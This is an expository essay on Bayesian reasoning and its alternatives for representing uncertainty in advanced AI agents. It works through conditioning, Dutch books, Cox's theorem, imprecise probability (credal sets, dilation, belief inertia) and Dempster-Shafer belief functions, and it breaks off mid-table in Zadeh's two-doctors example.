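# Non-Bayesian formalisms for uncertainty and their fitness for advanced AI agents

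## What Bayesian reasoning assumes, and what is asked of an advanced agent

Bayesian reasoning is a theory of how an agent should hold beliefs, revise them and act on them when it is uncertain about the world. The agent assigns every proposition a probability, updates these by one fixed rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action whose results are best on average. Some of the core ideas date back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes, and the theory is now widely influential in philosophy, statistics and artificial intelligence.

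Other formalisms for uncertainty change one or more of those parts, and four of them have a substantial literature. Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The theory of belief functions, or Dempster-Shafer theory, can assign weight to a set of answers based on evidence without dividing that weight among them. Possibility theory rates how possible each answer remains given the evidence, and gives a proposition the rating of the most possible answer it includes. Ranking theory gives each proposition a whole-number degree of disbelief, so an agent can believe something firmly and still have a rule for giving it up.

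The choice of formalism matters for an advanced AI agent, meaning a system that makes and carries out long plans with little supervision. Such an agent will meet situations its designers did not foresee, and what it does in them will depend partly on how it represents what it does not know.

### Belief, evidence and choice

Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of states, which are all the ways the world could be. Exactly one state is actual. An event, or proposition, is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of states in which it rains. A probability distribution P assigns a number to each event. In Huber's *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, these numbers obey three rules: no event has a probability below 0; the set of all states has probability 1; and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. A Bayesian interprets P(A)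 as the agent's degree of belief in A.

When the agent learns that E is true, and learns nothing more, it replaces each P(A) with

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

This is conditioning. It amounts to two steps: drop every state that conflicts with E to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Take a walker who thinks that rain has probability 0.6 and who also knows something about air pressure:

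| | Pressure falling | Pressure steady |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| No rain | 0.12 | 0.28 |

The walker sees on a barometer that the pressure is steady, so the probabilities in the left column become zero. The right column sums to 0.40, and dividing its entries by 0.40 gives probabilities of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. Steady pressure is compatible with both remaining states, so their ratio stays 3 to 7.

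Everything here was calculated from the four numbers in the table. They are the walker's prior, the distribution an agent holds before the evidence arrives. The rules of probability place almost no constraints on the prior. Suppose researchers observe a hundred ravens, all of them black. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, some coherent priors then raise the probability that the next raven is black, and others lower it. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, most often by applying the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability unless there is a reason not to.

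To act on its beliefs, the agent also needs utilities, numbers that measure how much it prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes across states, weighted by each state's probability. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. If the probability of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. After the walker looks at the barometer, the probability of rain is 0.3, so leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the walker leaves it.

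The gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would rank as before, but with a 0.6 probability of rain, leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4 for taking it.

### Why many hold that rational belief must take this form

The best-known argument for the probability rules uses bets. Suppose an agent believes A to degree 0.75 and not-A to degree 0.30, though the rules require the two to sum to 1. If degrees of belief fix the prices an agent will pay, it will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is false. It will then have spent $105 to collect $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Agents whose betting prices obey the probability rules are immune to Dutch books. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the argument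 to conditioning.

The weak point in the betting argument is the link between belief and betting. Huber imagines a woman who bets 5.2 euros to 4.8 on sunshine but sensibly refuses to bet 520,000 to 480,000, though her belief about the weather hasn't changed. James Joyce's argument from accuracy avoids bets. It scores beliefs by their squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. By this measure, incoherent degrees of belief of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A are farther from the truth than 0.725 and 0.275, whether A is true or false.

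Leonard Savage started from preferences instead. In his 1954 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out, an act is a function from states to outcomes, and six axioms constrain an agent's preferences among acts. One requires the preferences to be complete (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitive. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires the agent to ignore any state in which the two acts have the same outcome when comparing them. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all six axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under exactly one probability distribution.

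Transitivity has a strong defence, because an agent that will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up where it began with less money. The case for completeness is weaker. Many decision theorists think that rationality constrains the preferences an agent has but does not require a preference between every pair of options. Most of them still want it to be possible to fill any gaps without violating the other axioms.

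The third route is a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox assumed only that belief is a real number, that belief in not-A depends only on belief in A, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in B and belief in A given B. He concluded that belief must be probability, perhaps on a different scale. Peter Cheeseman called the result the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory". Halpern's *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* quotes this remark, then shows that the theorem fails when there are finitely many states.

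The usual repair is a density condition. Roughly, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be a chain of nested events whose conditional degrees of belief come as close to those numbers as one likes. This requires infinitely many states, and in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* Halpern does not consider the condition natural, since many AI domains are finite. Halpern also notes that real-valued belief is already a strong assumption, since it rules out pairs of events that the agent cannot compare.

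Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does without real numbers and without the density condition. His four requirements on the plausibility of a proposition given a premise are these:

- Logically equivalent formulas are interchangeable.
- Defining a new symbol changes nothing.
- Adding irrelevant information changes nothing.
- If the premise makes A imply B but not the reverse, A is strictly less plausible than B.

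Of the ways to assign true and false that fit the premise, some fraction make A true, and the plausibility of A must therefore behave like that fraction. This result is much cleaner than Cox's, but it assumes that the premise contains all the relevant information in propositional form. Van Horn leaves open whether looser information, such as a tendency for two things to occur together, can take that form.

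All of these arguments assume some definiteness from the start. The betting argument in its simple form assumes one price per proposition, Savage assumes complete preferences, Cox assumes one real number, and Van Horn still assumes one plausibility value for each proposition and premise. Glenn Shafer, one of the two people Dempster-Shafer theory is named after, rejects both Cox's single number and his rule for negation. Cedric Smith and Peter Walley loosened the link between belief and betting, and their version of the Dutch book argument supports a weaker norm that allows degrees of belief to be unsharp. So the dispute is mostly about whether an agent with very little information must still have a definite number. Van Horn's theorem assigns the number one half even to an atomic proposition (one that cannot be broken down into simpler ones) that the premise never mentions.

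### Ignorance and balanced evidence

Someone has tossed one coin ten thousand times and counted five thousand heads. Nobody has seen a second coin, which may be bent in either direction. A Bayesian will usually assign each coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads on its next toss. That number rests on a great deal of balanced evidence for the tested coin, but on little or no evidence for the unseen one. John Maynard Keynes made this distinction in 1921, arguing that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but in both cases adds what he called weight.

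Bayesians have a good reply, which is that the agent represents the difference in how readily it revises its probability for each coin. An agent that starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely will, after h heads in n tosses, give the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. One more head raises that probability from 0.5 to about 0.50005 for the tested coin and from 0.5 to about 0.67 for the unseen coin.

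The difference cannot affect a single bet, because expected utility depends only on the probability of heads, which is the same for both coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes this point against the reply. Many people would rather bet on the tested coin (Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem is the famous case), and readiness to change one's mind does not make that preference rational by Bayesian standards. Whether it should count as rational is a separate question, and a committed Bayesian will say no. A Bayesian agent that judges bets by expected value also cannot decline both sides of a bet for lack of information. If one side has expected value e, the other has −e, so at least one of them is acceptable.

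It is also hard to say which probability represents ignorance. For a coin, 0.5 looks natural, but the choice is less clear when an agent knows only that a quantity X lies between 1 and 2. If it spreads its probability evenly over X, the proposition "X is below 1.5" gets a probability of one half. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1/X, which describes the same quantity, that proposition gets two thirds. Climate scientists face this problem with ice in clouds, which they can describe by how fast it falls or by the inverse, how long it stays up.

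In an odder example from Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How probable is it that the next object is toothpaste? Some objective Bayesians answer such questions by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, the one that assumes least beyond the evidence, but which distribution that is depends on the language in which the agent describes the possibilities.

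### Zero probabilities and the true hypothesis

Conditioning on E gives not-E a probability of zero, and later conditioning can't raise it, because it only multiplies or divides that zero. The agent can't condition on not-E itself, because the formula would then divide by zero. Suppose the walker conditions on "the pressure is steady" and then finds that the barometer needle was stuck. Further conditioning can't restore any probability to the states in which the pressure was falling. A more careful Bayesian would have conditioned only on what the needle showed, or would have used Richard Jeffrey's variant of the rule, which allows for uncertain evidence.

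A hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there, whatever the evidence for it. Bayesian reasoning therefore depends heavily on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses the agent considers. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay that introduces infra-Bayesianism, explains that if the prior gives the true hypothesis any nonzero probability, an agent that follows a fixed policy will eventually predict its observations well. Without realizability, the agent's predictions may never converge to anything close to the truth.

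The essay argues that AI agents in the real world are always in the worse position, because the world is more complex than any hypothesis they can compute. It also contains their own hardware and other agents that model them in turn.

### Six properties

Which formalism suits an advanced agent depends on what people need from it. Six properties matter for safety. A Bayesian agent may already have some of them, or may be able to get them with a better prior or more computation, so an alternative formalism has to be judged on what it requires as well as on what it makes possible.

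1. The agent should distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. One that treats a blank like a well-measured one half may act boldly in just those situations that nobody understands.

2. It should recover from firm errors, and from evidence that someone later withdraws. Sensors fail and people plant false records, and an agent that can never reopen a question will carry the mistake into everything it does afterwards.

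3. It should be able to choose without an arbitrary prior and without being exploitable, that is, open to a series of trades that leaves it worse off whatever happens. Developers can hardly vouch for behaviour that hangs on a number someone picked for convenience, and an adversary could drain the resources of an agent that accepts sure losses.

4. It should have guarantees that hold when none of its hypotheses is true. Safety researchers want to prove things about how an AI system will behave in an unknown environment, and a proof that assumes realizability may not apply to the environment the system is actually in.

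5. It should keep accepting human correction. This calls for deference, in the sense of leaving a decision to a human, including the decision to switch the agent off, because people can repair a wrong goal or a false belief only while the agent lets them.

6. It should report its uncertainty honestly, and in a form that others can test. People who must decide when to rely on a system need statements of confidence that later events can show to be wrong.

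## Imprecise probability: beliefs as sets of probability distributions

A Bayesian gives heads the same probability for the tested coin and the unseen coin because each coin gets only one number. With imprecise probability, all the distributions in the set can give heads a probability of about 0.5 for the tested coin, while their probabilities for the unseen coin may range from 0 to 1. Each distribution obeys the ordinary rules of probability, so imprecise probability is closer to an extension of Bayesian reasoning than to a replacement for it.

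### Credal sets and the prices they set

Such a set is a credal set, and the usual definition requires it to be closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so every event has a smallest and a largest probability. A convex set includes every weighted average of its members. Philosophers picture the set as a committee in which each member has a complete Bayesian opinion, and the agent believes whatever the members agree on.

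Take Ellsberg's urn. It holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. An event's lower probability is the smallest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the largest:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
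|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The upper probability of an event is one minus the lower probability of its negation. Lower probabilities need not be additive. Blue and yellow each have a lower probability of 0, but "blue or yellow" has a lower probability of 2/3, because every distribution in the set assigns the two colors a total probability of 2/3.

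Requiring a set of distributions to be convex can conflict with judgments of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two distributions that both treat X and Y as independent. One gives X and Y a probability of 1/3 each, and the other gives them 2/3 each. Their even mixture gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each, so independence would require "X and Y" to have a probability of 1/4, but the mixture gives it 5/18. A convex set that contains both distributions therefore also contains some in which X and Y are dependent, even if the agent is sure that they are independent.

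The same construction works for bets. If a bet pays f(ω) in state ω, each member of the credal set gives it an expected value, and the smallest of these is the bet's lower expectation:

lower E(f) = the minimum, over all P in the set, of Σ P(ω) f(ω).

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book shaped the field, called the lower expectation a lower prevision and interpreted it as a buying price, the most that the agent is committed to paying for the bet. The upper expectation is the selling price, the least at which the agent is committed to selling it. A ticket that pays $90 if the marble is blue has an expected value of anything from $0 to $60. The agent need not pay anything for the ticket or sell it for less than $60, and it can decline to trade at prices in between. A Bayesian's buying and selling prices are equal, so a Bayesian can't decline both sides of a bet. The agent's buying price for a bundle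 can also exceed the sum of its buying prices for the parts. It will pay nothing for the blue ticket alone or the yellow ticket alone, but $60 for the pair.

Walley built the theory on bets because lower probabilities lose information. Suppose one agent's credal set contains every distribution that gives each of three colours a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. A second agent's set contains only the distributions (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), along with their mixtures. Every event has the same lower and upper probability for both agents. But the first agent will pay up to $7, and the second up to $8, for a ticket that pays nothing on the first colour, $10 on the second and $20 on the third.

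A credal set may describe either an outsider's partial knowledge of an agent that has a single distribution, or an agent that has no single distribution. Isaac Levi thought the second case was the interesting one. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, compare it to an election poll with undecided voters. The lower figure for a candidate is the share of voters pledged to that candidate, and the upper figure is the share not pledged to the opponent. Better polling won't close the gap, because those voters haven't decided. The claims that follow concern agents of this second kind.

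### Conditioning every member

When the agent learns B, it conditions each member of the set on B. This is the generalised Bayes rule, which Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, state as follows:

lower P(A | B) = the minimum, over all P in the set, of P(A and B) / P(B).

The upper probability is the corresponding maximum. The strict form of the rule requires B to have a lower probability above zero, so that updating never involves dividing by zero. A looser form drops the distributions that assign B zero probability.

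Suppose someone draws a marble from the urn and truthfully answers whether it is yellow. If the answer is no, a distribution in the set that gave blue a probability of b now gives red (1/3) / (1/3 + b). This falls from 1 to 1/3 as b rises from 0 to 2/3, so the evidence has made the agent's belief in red less precise, widening it from exactly 1/3 to the interval from 1/3 to 1. If the answer is yes, every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 0.

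Under this rule, as in ordinary conditioning, a hypothesis stays at probability zero if every member of the set puts it there. Credal sets alone therefore don't help an agent that has firmly ruled out something true, but they might handle ignorance better.

### The argument from evidence

The main philosophical case for credal sets has two premises:

1. Some bodies of evidence do not single out one probability.
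2. A belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it.

It follows that, given such evidence, a rational belief is not a single probability.

The support for premise 1 comes mostly from examples. In Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, a friend puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847, and the reader is meant to find the later digits silly. A commenter replied that 0.5 is just as precise and that the extra digits would hardly ever affect a decision. That seems right, and it weakens the example.

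Suppose an engineer knows that each of two safeguards fails one time in ten but has no information about whether they fail together. The probability that both fail could be anything from 0 to 0.1. Treating the failures as independent gives 0.01, but the engineer has no evidence favoring that figure over 0.05.

James Joyce's example of a coin whose bias is completely unknown bears on both premises. A Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over every possible bias must give "fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses" a probability of 17/101. A fair die lands on one with probability 1/6, which is smaller by 1/606. So this Bayesian must consider it a mistake to bet $100 on the die when they could have bet it on the coin, and Joyce doubts that anyone's evidence could justify so specific a verdict. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga argues against this view but quotes Levi's more general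 statement of it, that on some evidence a determinate number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that intervals are arbitrary too. If the evidence about the bag of toothpaste and jellyfish can't justify 0.44 over 0.45, it can't justify the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over the interval from 0.2 to 0.80001. Carr considers three ways out:

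- The defender of sets could say that several intervals are permissible. A Bayesian can say the same about several numbers, and the argument from evidence then gives no reason to prefer sets.
- The defender could insist on the interval from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chance is unknown. Since people almost never know objective chances, nearly every uncertain belief would then be vacuous.
- The defender could give the set a vague edge by weighting its members according to how well they fit the evidence. But a weighted set yields a weighted average, and the weights look just like a Bayesian's degrees of belief about what the evidence supports.

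Carr also attacks premise 2. An agent can believe "heads" to degree 0.5 while having no idea what the coin's chance of heads is, so the 0.5 describes the agent's state of mind rather than the coin. On this view, murky evidence calls for uncertainty about which belief is rational, and an agent can have that uncertainty alongside a precise belief. Carr compares this to a promise to pay £100 if a friend wears neon yellow trousers. If the friend turns up in a borderline shade, it may be indeterminate whether the promise binds, but nobody concludes that the promiser must pay in some indeterminate way.

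DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) concedes that the endpoints of an interval are arbitrary, but argues that a model with some arbitrary choices can still be less arbitrary than one that forces a choice everywhere. An agent that can't say how to balance the considerations for and against a proposition usually can't say how to weight the distributions in its credal set either. It could name a weighting if forced to, but that weighting would not obviously reflect what it believes.

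The essay's example is whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Someone who has weighed many considerations and can't tell might then learn that an open letter for a pause has grown from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If they had put the probability that a pause would lower the risk at precisely 0.5, even this weak evidence should make them think it more likely than not. If they had a set of probabilities from, say, 0.3 to 0.7, each would rise slightly, but the set would still include values on both sides of 0.5, so they still couldn't tell. DiGiovanni thinks the second response is often the reasonable one. This is one of the few cases where the two views clearly imply different behaviour.

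Defenders of best guesses also argue that precise forecasts of geopolitical events do better than chance, which would be hard to explain if the precision were meaningless. DiGiovanni answers that this record justifies perhaps two decimal places in the areas where forecasters have been tested, and is little guide to the distant future. Defenders add that the problem would count against everyday decisions as well. Nobody can list every way in which eating a sandwich might end badly, yet people eat sandwiches, and long-range decisions may differ from that only in degree. A judgment can also have good grounds that nobody can yet state, as when mathematicians sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it.

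These are fair points, and the one about mathematicians is the best, though it depends on a track record that long-range judgments lack. Some defenders go further and say that unknown considerations can be expected to cancel out. This argument is much weaker, because expecting them to cancel out is itself a precise judgment about the balance of things the agent hasn't thought of.

Both formalisms need choices that the evidence does not supply, so the argument from evidence can't show that rationality requires sets. Carr's objection is still compatible with the weaker claim that sets allow different behaviour. Carr's uncertain Bayesian has a single price for each bet, whereas an agent with a credal set can decline to trade.

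### Dilation

Let X be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads. Let Y be a proposition independent of X, with a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A reliable witness says only whether X and Y have the same truth value.

If a member of the credal set gives Y the probability y, it gives "X is true and they agree" a probability of 0.5y. It gives "they agree" a probability of 0.5y + 0.5(1 − y), which is 0.5 whatever y is. The probability of X after "agree" is the first probability divided by the second, which is y. By the same steps, the probability of X after "disagree" is 1 − y.

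| Probability of Y | X beforehand | X after "agree" | X after "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Across the whole set, the belief in X widens from exactly 0.5 to the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 whichever answer comes, an effect called dilation. The marble example was milder because only one of its two answers widened the belief in red.

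Roger White made dilation a central objection to credal sets, using a coin with a mystery proposition written on one side and its negation on the other. He argued that agreement with a proposition the agent knows nothing about seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. He also objected that the agent can foresee the dilation. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle says, roughly, that an agent's present belief should match what it expects to believe later, so an agent that knows its belief will be spread out tomorrow should apparently spread it out today.

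Joyce's side has a good answer to the first complaint. Agreement is irrelevant to X only if Y has a probability of exactly 0.5. For a member that gives Y a probability of 0.9, agreement is strong evidence for heads, and for a member that gives Y 0.1, it is strong evidence against heads. An agent that doesn't know which member to trust knows that the report matters but not in which direction.

A clinical trial example from Gong and Meng helps explain why new information can make a probability less precise. A fair lottery decides which of two patients, Oreta and Tang, gets treatment I and which gets treatment II. Before the lottery, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is one half by symmetry. Once the assignment is known, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows which treatment is better. The first probability was precise only because the lottery was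 random, and knowing the result removes that randomness.

Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most dramatic examples rely on a confusion about independence. If X is independent of the evidence under every distribution in the set, conditioning doesn't change the probability of X, so dilation can't occur. In the case above, X is independent of Y but not of the report. The ratio of P(X and agree) to P(X) × P(agree) would be 1 under independence, but here it is 2y, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.8. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, found exceptions to Pedersen and Wheeler's account of exactly when dilation happens, and Pedersen and Wheeler published a repair in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (2019). The exceptions don't affect the simpler point about independence, which follows from the definitions.

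The complaint about Reflection is harder to answer. Each member of the credal set satisfies the principle. For example, the one with y = 0.9 gives equal probability to a later value of 0.9 or 0.1, which average 0.5. The two later credal sets also differ, even though the interval for X is the same in both, because one gives agreement probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0. But Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that combining Joyce's account with Reflection can produce inconsistent beliefs, so defenders of the account must reject the principle or accept a precise belief in White's case.

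The agent would pay up to $50 for a ticket worth $100 if X is true, and it knows that after the report it will pay no more than $10. Under some decision rules, it would pay not to hear the report. Dilation also makes the width of an interval a poor measure of how much evidence is behind it. The agent's belief in X was sharp at first because the coin was fair, and it became wide after the agent learned more.

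### Belief inertia

An agent that starts with no information should at least be able to learn. Suppose its credal set includes every Beta prior for a coin's bias. A Beta prior works as though the agent had already seen a heads and b tails, where a and b can be any positive numbers. After h heads in n real tosses, it gives the next head a probability of

(h + a) / (n + a + b).

Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. After a thousand heads in a row, the member with a = 1 and b = 1,000,000 still gives the next head a probability of about 0.001, and the member with those numbers reversed gives it nearly 1. However long the run, some member has enough imaginary tails to outweigh it, so the prediction still covers every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

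This is belief inertia, and it doesn't depend on Beta priors. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other. Each head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by nine. Ten heads in a row are strong evidence for that hypothesis, but they would only bring prior odds of one to 3.5 billion to about even. A vacuous credal set contains that prior and others more extreme. Gong and Meng prove the general result that the generalised Bayes rule cannot narrow a vacuous prior, however strong the data.

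This did not trouble Walley, who thought a vacuous prior a trivial model of a trivial state and recommended near-vacuous priors instead. Susanna Rinard concludes that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate belief. Others would change the update rule so that it discards distributions that made the evidence extremely improbable, though the details need work. All of these responses challenge the argument from evidence, because its most natural application was to assign the whole interval when there is no evidence.

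Walley's practical repair is the imprecise Dirichlet model. It fixes the total number of imaginary tosses at s and lets only their split between heads and tails vary. After h heads in n tosses, the interval for the next head is

[h / (n + s), (h + s) / (n + s)].

With s = 2, the interval is [0, 1] before any toss. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, it is [8/12, 10/12], or about 0.67 to 0.83, with Laplace's answer of 9/12 at the midpoint. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is only 2/1,002 wide.

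The model also works well for Elga's bag. Two of the first three objects were toothpaste, so the probability that the next one is toothpaste lies in the interval [2/5, 4/5], however the agent classifies everything else. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gets 3/5 if the categories are "toothpaste" and "other", but 3/13 if there are ten categories.

The model's assumptions about the coin make learning possible. The choice of s determines how fast the agent learns, and the evidence does not settle it. With s = 20, 8 heads in 10 tosses would give [8/30, 28/30]. The model also strongly constrains the probabilities of patterns. With s = 2 and no tosses yet, the agent is vacuous about the first toss, but its upper probability that the first two tosses will differ is only 1/3. The model also treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant. If 500 heads are followed by 500 tails, the agent predicts heads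 with a probability very close to one half, although someone has probably swapped the coin. In a changing environment, the agent would be confidently wrong in the same way, as would a Bayesian using Laplace's rule.

### What the calculations cost

The imprecise Dirichlet model takes little computation because it has a formula for its lower and upper probabilities. In general, the agent has to search its credal set for the smallest and largest values of a probability or expectation. When linear inequalities define the set, finding a lower expectation is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly if there are few states. Computing conditional probabilities takes only a little more work.

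Lists of states are usually long, since even thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations. Bayesians often manage such problems with a network that records which variables depend directly on which, so that each variable needs only a small table of probabilities. If 20 of those probabilities are known only as intervals, setting each to one of its endpoints gives 2^20 (just over a million) possible precise networks, and the highest and lowest answers are among them. Algorithms can sometimes avoid checking them all. But even on networks without loops, where inference with a single distribution is fast, exact inference with credal sets is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

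An agent can save time by checking only a sample of a credal set's members. The sample may miss the extremes, so the interval it produces is often too narrow and never too wide. An agent that adopted credal sets to represent its ignorance honestly would then overstate what it knows. The agent can instead compute outer bounds, which are sure to contain the true interval but may be too wide to guide a decision.

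## Belief functions: evidence that supports sets of answers

Under the generalised Bayes rule, an agent with a vacuous credal set learns nothing, however strong its evidence. The theory of belief functions avoids this problem by starting from pieces of evidence instead of probability distributions. An agent with no information adopts whatever its first piece of evidence supports. This requires a separate rule for pooling evidence, which people have argued about for decades.

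### Mass, belief and plausibility

Suppose a patient has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. A mass function m gives each set of answers a weight between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0, and the weights sum to 1. The mass on a set is the support that the evidence gives to that set and to nothing more specific. An examination might produce these masses:

| Set of answers | Mass |
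|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.4 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 0.3 |
| Concussion or tumour | 0.1 |
| Any of the three | 0.2 |

The mass of 0.3 supports "meningitis or concussion" as a pair. The evidence does not show how to divide that mass between the two, so it does not justify assigning 0.15 to each.

Belief in A is the total mass that implies A, and the plausibility of A is the total mass compatible with it:

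Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over every set B inside A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over every set B that overlaps A

| Proposition | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tumour | 0 | 0.3 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 0.7 | 1 |
| Concussion or tumour | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Concussion alone has no mass, so belief in it is 0. Its plausibility is 0.6, the sum of the masses of the three sets that include it. The plausibility of any proposition is one minus the belief in its negation.

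Huber treats the mass that supports neither a proposition nor its negation as a measure of ignorance. For the coin with ten thousand recorded tosses, an agent can put about half its mass on heads and half on tails, so the belief and plausibility of heads are both about 0.5. For the unseen coin it can put all its mass on "heads or tails", which gives heads a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. That mass function is vacuous. At the other extreme, a mass function with all its weight on single answers is an ordinary probability distribution. (If the sets are nested, each inside the next, the result is a form of possibility theory.)

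### From Dempster's mapping to Shafer's witness

The mathematics comes from the statistician Arthur Dempster. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) starts with a probability distribution on one space and links each point of that space to a set of points in another. The mass on a set of answers is the total probability of the points linked to exactly that set.

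Dubois explains in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories* that an opinion poll works this way. The first space contains the voters, each equally likely to be drawn, and the second contains the candidates. A voter who answers "someone on the left" is linked to three candidates. If 20% of voters give that answer, the set of those three candidates gets a mass of 0.2.

Glenn Shafer began studying Dempster's articles intensively in 1971, as a doctoral student, and developed them into a theory of evidence. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls deciding to reserve the word "probability" for objective chances and to call Dempster's lower probabilities degrees of belief. His 1976 book made the theory famous, mostly outside statistics.

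In Shafer's standard example, Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car, and witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time. If she is reliable, the tree fell. If she isn't, her statement isn't evidence either way, and the tree may still have fallen. So "it fell" gets a mass of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to "it fell or it didn't". Belief that it didn't fall is 0, whereas if the probability that it fell were 0.9, the probability that it didn't would have to be 0.1.

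If a second independent witness agrees with Betty and is equally reliable, the chance that both are unreliable is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so belief rises to 0.99. Bishop George Hooper worked out this rule for concurring witnesses in the seventeenth century. When a witness supports a proposition to degree p, Shafer defines the weight of that evidence as −log(1 − p). Because the uncommitted masses (1 − p) multiply, the weights add.

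### Dempster's rule of combination

Hooper's calculation is a special case of Dempster's rule, which combines any two mass functions on the same list of answers:

1. Pair every set from the first mass function with every set from the second, and multiply their masses.
2. Give each product to the intersection of the two sets, that is, the answers they share.
3. If the two sets share no answer, add the product to a running total K, the conflict.
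4. Drop the conflict and divide every other total by 1 − K, so that the masses sum to 1 again.

For any non-empty set A, the combined mass is

m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) over all pairs whose intersection is A] / (1 − K).

Suppose Sally, who is as reliable as Betty, says that no tree fell. The conflict between their reports is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. "It fell" and "it didn't" each get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and 0.01 stays uncommitted. Dividing these three values by the remaining 0.19 gives about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05.

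Step 4 is well justified here. Betty and Sally contradict each other, so they can't both be reliable. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer removes that case and rescales the other three, which is ordinary conditioning applied to the witnesses' reliability. For evidence with more than two possible meanings, Shafer imagines a message in a randomly chosen code. Each code has a known probability and decodes the message into a different set of answers. The rule then drops any pair of codes that would make two messages contradict each other.

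The order of combination doesn't matter, and a vacuous mass function changes nothing, because intersecting any set with the full list leaves that set unchanged. An agent that starts out ignorant can therefore learn from evidence. Ten independent witnesses who agree, each reliable half the time, raise its belief in their answer from 0 to 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Shafer's book requires the two belief functions to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". If Sally is only repeating what Betty told her, Hooper's rule for hearsay gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whereas Dempster's rule would give 0.99. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least has machinery for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that Bayesians also need intuition before they can use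 their machinery, since they cannot establish from the mathematics alone that conditioning suits the case.

The reply is fair, but a Bayesian who knows that Sally talks to Betty can specify the probability of each of Sally's statements given Betty's. Dempster's rule doesn't take these probabilities as input, so its user has to redescribe the problem in more detail until the remaining uncertainties are independent, and may not know how.

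### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, devised the best-known objection. Two doctors examine the patient. The first gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumour 0.01, and the second gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The products are:

| | Second doctor: concussion (0.99) | Second doctor: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
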